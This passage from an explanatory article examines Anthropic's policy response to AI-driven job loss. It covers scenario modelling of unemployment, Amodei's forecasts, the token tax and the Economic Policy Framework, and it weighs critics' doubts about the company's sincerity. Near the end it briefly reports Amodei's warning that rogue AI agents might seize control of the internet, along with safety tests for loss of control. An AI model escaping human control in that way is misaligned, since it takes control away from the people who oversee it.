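In the middle scenario this is 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which means that a worker or machine gets 57% more done. GDP rises by more than 3% because firms also invest in more equipment.

The model has two groups of workers, and only those in cognitive occupations are exposed to AI. These occupations cover management, professional, sales and office work, and employ 62% of American workers. When AI takes over some of their tasks, employers want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. Wages adjust slowly, so employers lay people off in the meantime. A software engineer who loses her job may have to look for work in construction or transport, where her search is much less effective than in her old field. Finding a job in a new occupation takes three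 months in the modest scenario and about thirteen in the extreme one, by the conversion the authors use in a public survey.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
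| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while the owners of capital earn 81% more. A tax on wages would therefore miss nearly all of the extra income.

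Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario requires AI use to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years, and some economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment. Others felt that the modest scenario understates what is already visible, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

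The model's omissions matter most in the extreme case. It leaves out recessions and the further job losses that can follow when laid-off workers spend less. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could eliminate the manual jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Adding these would probably raise the model's unemployment figures. The model also omits government help for people changing occupations, which could lower them.

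### Testing Amodei's forecast

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since 2025. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", Lichtenberg reports. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase demand for it. But to keep employment steady in his example, customers would have to buy about ten times as much of what those workers produce. That is plausible for software but hard to imagine for payroll processing or tax returns. In June he warned again that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for government support.

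Amodei's original forecast of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years runs until May 2030. The first year has passed without an increase: unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, the same as when he spoke. He also said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but the two studies of young workers found far smaller declines, of around 13% or 14%.

None of this refutes the forecast for 2030. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios all start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the calm labour market McCrory described fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory's forecast extends only to July 2027.

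Only the model's extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range for unemployment, and its 11.9% is near the bottom. That scenario has growth of 15% a year, whereas Amodei imagined 20% unemployment with growth of 10%. For unemployment to reach the upper half of his range, AI would have to be considerably more disruptive than Anthropic's economists assume even in their most extreme case, or one of the forces the model omits would have to be large.

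The lower end is easier to imagine. Unemployment would have to rise almost six points in less than four years to reach 10%, and in the US it doubled from 5% to 10% in less time during the recession of 2007–2009. But a collapse in spending caused that rise, whereas Amodei expects the losses to come during a boom, when employers normally compete for workers.

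## How did Anthropic's policy widen from catastrophic risk to distribution?

Anthropic's early policy positions were mostly about catastrophic risk. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy lists safety requirements for future models. In 2024 Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor later vetoed. He had mixed feelings about it because he thought detailed rules written before anyone understood the risks could create a lot of paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic then supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require AI developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. It also pushed for limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that such steps were not enough but had felt like "all that was possible".

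### What Amodei thought in 2024

Amodei was worried about AI's effect on work before Anthropic had a policy on it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, seven months before the Axios interview, he asked how people would survive economically if AI did everything. He was fairly relaxed about the near future because he thought people would concentrate on the parts of a job that AI couldn't do, an argument he repeated in May 2026. In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He suspected that even a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He also raised stranger possibilities, such as AI systems running a capitalist economy and distributing resources to people. He didn't propose a tax in the section on work.

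He made a similar point in an interview covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO says a universal basic income isn't enough*, where he called reorganising the economy "a conversation among humanity" that no single company could settle. He had therefore raised the concern before May 2025, when he added a deadline of one to five years and a specific tax.

### Research grants and borrowed ideas

A month after the Axios interview, Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program. It offered researchers grants of up to $50,000, planned policy meetings in Washington and London, and promised to keep publishing data from the Economic Index. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* that the company planned to award 20 to 50 grants, which would cost at most $2.5 million in total. The programme committed Anthropic to paying for research but not to any policy.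 Sarah Heck, who ran Anthropic's policy programmes, told Albergotti that she wanted the new one to be as "politically agnostic" as possible. That autumn Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding it.

In October 2025 Anthropic published nine policy ideas, mostly from outside experts, and sorted them by how badly AI might disrupt work. They ranged from giving employers $10,000 a year for worker training to setting up public investment funds with stakes in AI companies. One proposal, from Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, would spend about $700 million a year to help people who lose their jobs to automation. A 3% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current revenue would raise more than four times that amount.

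Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions, except for faster permits for data centres and power plants, which it said it had consistently advocated. It therefore gave its firmest support to the idea that would most directly help its own business. But it also presented taxes that it acknowledged would reduce its profits.

### Amodei's case for progressive taxation

The clearest link between the company's old and new concerns is in Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He first covers AI systems that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, and governments that use it to repress people, then turns to jobs and wealth. He connects these risks through power, since people could lose control of their future to AI systems, to a dictatorship, or to a few individuals rich enough to dictate government policy. He also worries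 that mass job loss would cause public anger and unrest, which would make the other dangers harder to deal with.

He gives four reasons why workers may not recover as they did after earlier technologies:

- AI is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It affects many similar jobs at once. If it only disrupted finance, a graduate could move into law or consulting, but AI may disrupt all three.
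- It tends to overtake less able workers first, and ability is harder to change than skills.
- Developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for people.

He had also become more sceptical of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small cost of dealing with the person could outweigh what they contribute. He recognises that slow adoption by companies could give people more time.

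Amodei sees progressive taxation, which takes a larger share from the rich, as the natural response to fast growth and high inequality. The taxes could be general or aimed at AI companies. He thinks inequality on this scale would morally justify them, and he warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they'll get "a bad version designed by a mob". He names no rate, but he imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related firms earning about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion, less than half the cost of paying 10 million displaced workers $20,000 each.

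Amodei also says that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. These gifts could be worth far more than anything the company has spent on economic policy, but the donors choose where the money goes.

### The Economic Policy Framework

The company published its own proposals, the Economic Policy Framework, on 10 June 2026, together with Amodei's essay on policy. Anthropic (2026) recommends that the US government collect better data on AI and jobs, set up a small unit to watch for trouble, and modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. Further measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

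| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping workers, easier licensing, better job matching |
| About 10% | Unemployment benefits that automatically last longer | Help for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, limits on the pace of displacement |
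| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes to fund it | Possibly basic income or public stakes in AI companies, and more public spending on work such as teaching and health care |

The federal government already opens such investment accounts, also called capital accounts, for newborns. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults, workers in jobs exposed to AI and eventually all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. But the accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 takes about ten years to double. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't help people who lose their jobs soon, and says this is why the government should start early.

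Wage insurance would act faster. If a paralegal lost a $60,000 job and took one paying $45,000, the government could cover part or all of the $15,000 difference for a limited time. This would give her a reason to accept the new job instead of waiting for one like the job she lost. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. A US study found that wage insurance increased employment, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

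At 10% unemployment, benefits would automatically last longer, without Congress having to pass an emergency law each time. In the worst case, payments would gradually move towards the same amount for everyone. A former lawyer and a former cashier might start with very different payments, but after both had spent several years without work, it would be hard to justify paying the lawyer more.

Some of these measures could do harm if they last too long. Tax credits for keeping workers, for example, tie people's income more closely to having a job, which is unhelpful if there are permanently too few jobs. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its measures for the first two levels if that happens, although it would make wage insurance more generous. But it's hard to tell early on whether a rise in unemployment is temporary.

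### The research fund

Anthropic also promised $350 million. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's web page introducing the package, $200 million would go to an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million to a national fellowship. The fellowship would help people early in their careers bring the benefits of AI to communities across the US.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, invited universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits to apply but named no recipients. Most grants would be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects. Anthropic wrote that it had struggled to manage many small grants under the old programme, so it would no longer directly fund anything below $1 million.

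The fund could pay for trials of capital accounts, long-term basic income and guaranteed jobs, as well as a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a training programme to see whether it would cope with a sudden rise in unemployment. One of the questions is who would bear the cost of a token tax, because Anthropic says evidence on this is lacking. This research would be useful, but large trials often take years, and Amodei's original forecast runs only until 2030. Anthropic tries to address the delay by favouring researchers who will share early results.

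### What happened to the token tax?

Amodei and Anthropic have both continued to discuss taxes on AI, but neither has developed the 3% idea into a proposal.

| Date | Who | Position on tax | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | About 3% of AI revenue, "a reasonable solution" | Not specified |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Taxes on tokens or computing power "deserve serious study" | Moderate disruption, with measurable job losses and wage declines |
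| January 2026 | Amodei | Progressive taxes, general or aimed at AI companies | Extreme inequality |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains, to fund basic income | Large and permanent fall in demand for labour |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Levies on tokens, computing power or revenue, as one option among several | Unemployment above historical peaks |

Anthropic became more cautious about token taxes. In October 2025 it listed them among ideas for moderate disruption. By June 2026 it had moved them to the most extreme scenario, alongside higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes. Even for that scenario, it wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report describes the package accurately, but Fortune's headline for the report, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, overstates Anthropic's position.

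The threshold for that scenario is also very high. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* takes "historical peaks" to mean the 25% that the US reached in 1933. If so, unemployment could reach the top of Amodei's 10–20% forecast without triggering the tax he suggested in the same interview. Anthropic may instead have meant the post-war peak of just under 15%, reached in April 2020, but even the most extreme scenario from its economic model has unemployment at only 11.9%.

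There is a reasonable argument for waiting. Anthropic says new taxes become necessary when income shifts from wages to capital, which the current system taxes less, and that shift has barely begun. But governments need time to design and pass a tax, and one meant to steer developers towards tools that help workers, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, has to come early.

Members of Congress have since introduced specific bills that Anthropic could support or oppose. Osmonbekov reports that the company did not respond when Fortune asked in September 2026 whether it backed the proposed AI taxes or public ownership of AI companies.

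### Safety remained a priority

Alongside its economic proposals in June, Anthropic released a safety plan called the Advanced AI Framework. It would require independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The framework goes well beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

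By September he wanted a global slowdown in AI development. He called for it in a 3,800-word essay, days after an employee had resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He warned that rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on.

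Anthropic has also acted on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop the next one.

In a post on X late on 6 December, Amodei opposed a pause in AI development by the US alone but supported a global one that included China. He wrote that the chances of a global pause were "very low" "but we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports. In the same post, he said that the deployment of AI might have to slow because of the risks to employment, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief.

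Slowing deployment would not require slowing development. A company could keep training better models while businesses introduced them more gradually, giving workers more time to adapt. The June Framework already supported government rules to slow deployment at around 10% unemployment, as long as they applied to every company. The December remark may mean Amodei is now willing to act earlier. A token tax would also slow deployment somewhat by making AI more expensive, but the Framework discusses it only as a source of revenue and only at higher unemployment.

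### Is it sincere?

Albergotti reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to gain power and increase its valuation. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in June 2025 that OpenAI had seen "no evidence" of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reads the January essay as partly a marketing message, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to large companies. He adds that this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

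Amodei replies that he warns about job losses so that people can prepare, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom". He also rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing, and argues that people are worried because the risks are real. Probably the strongest evidence against the charge of hype is that Anthropic published research finding that unemployment has barely changed, which a company that only wanted to exaggerate AI's power would have little reason to do. On the other hand, speaking out doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Amodei notes that its valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with the government.

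The timing of the June package also invites suspicion, because Anthropic had just announced that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale could help explain why the company offered to pay its "fair share" without naming an amount, though it can't explain Amodei's concern about work, which goes back to at least 2024. Politicians were also looking for money. Huamani reports that on the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public.

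Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, suggested judging whether the Framework was a "credible commitment or cheap talk" partly by whether Anthropic shared equity with the public when it listed on the stock market. Anthropic had not promised to do so. Its proposal to put AI shares into capital accounts leaves open who would pay for the shares. The owners of AI companies would bear the cost if the companies donated them, and taxpayers would if the government bought them. Government buying would also add demand, which could push up the share price.

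The $350 million is substantial, but small for a company of Anthropic's size. It equals about two days of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, whereas a 3% tax would have cost $510 million in that quarter alone. Postponing a model may well cost Anthropic more, since losing just over 2% of a single quarter's revenue would exceed $350 million.

Anthropic argues that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. That is a good reason to want rules for the whole industry, but a weaker reason not to give away money or shares, because doing so wouldn't by itself drive customers elsewhere.

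Gizmodo mocked the Framework as "a concept of a plan". This is unfair to the first two levels, which contain many specific measures, some of which governments have already tried, but it describes the third level better. The Framework gives no tax rates, benefit amounts or total cost for any level, so it's impossible to say whether the money would be enough.

Another weakness is the Framework's reliance on unemployment. Windfall Trust points out that hiring would give an earlier warning, and findings by Anthropic's own economists on young workers support this. The Framework also tells governments to watch wages and the size of the labour force, but it doesn't say what level of either should trigger action.

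OpenAI has shown more interest in public ownership. Sam Altman met Bernie Sanders in June 2026 to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. Altman agreed that the public should have a stake, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Fortune whether it supported the bills in Congress.
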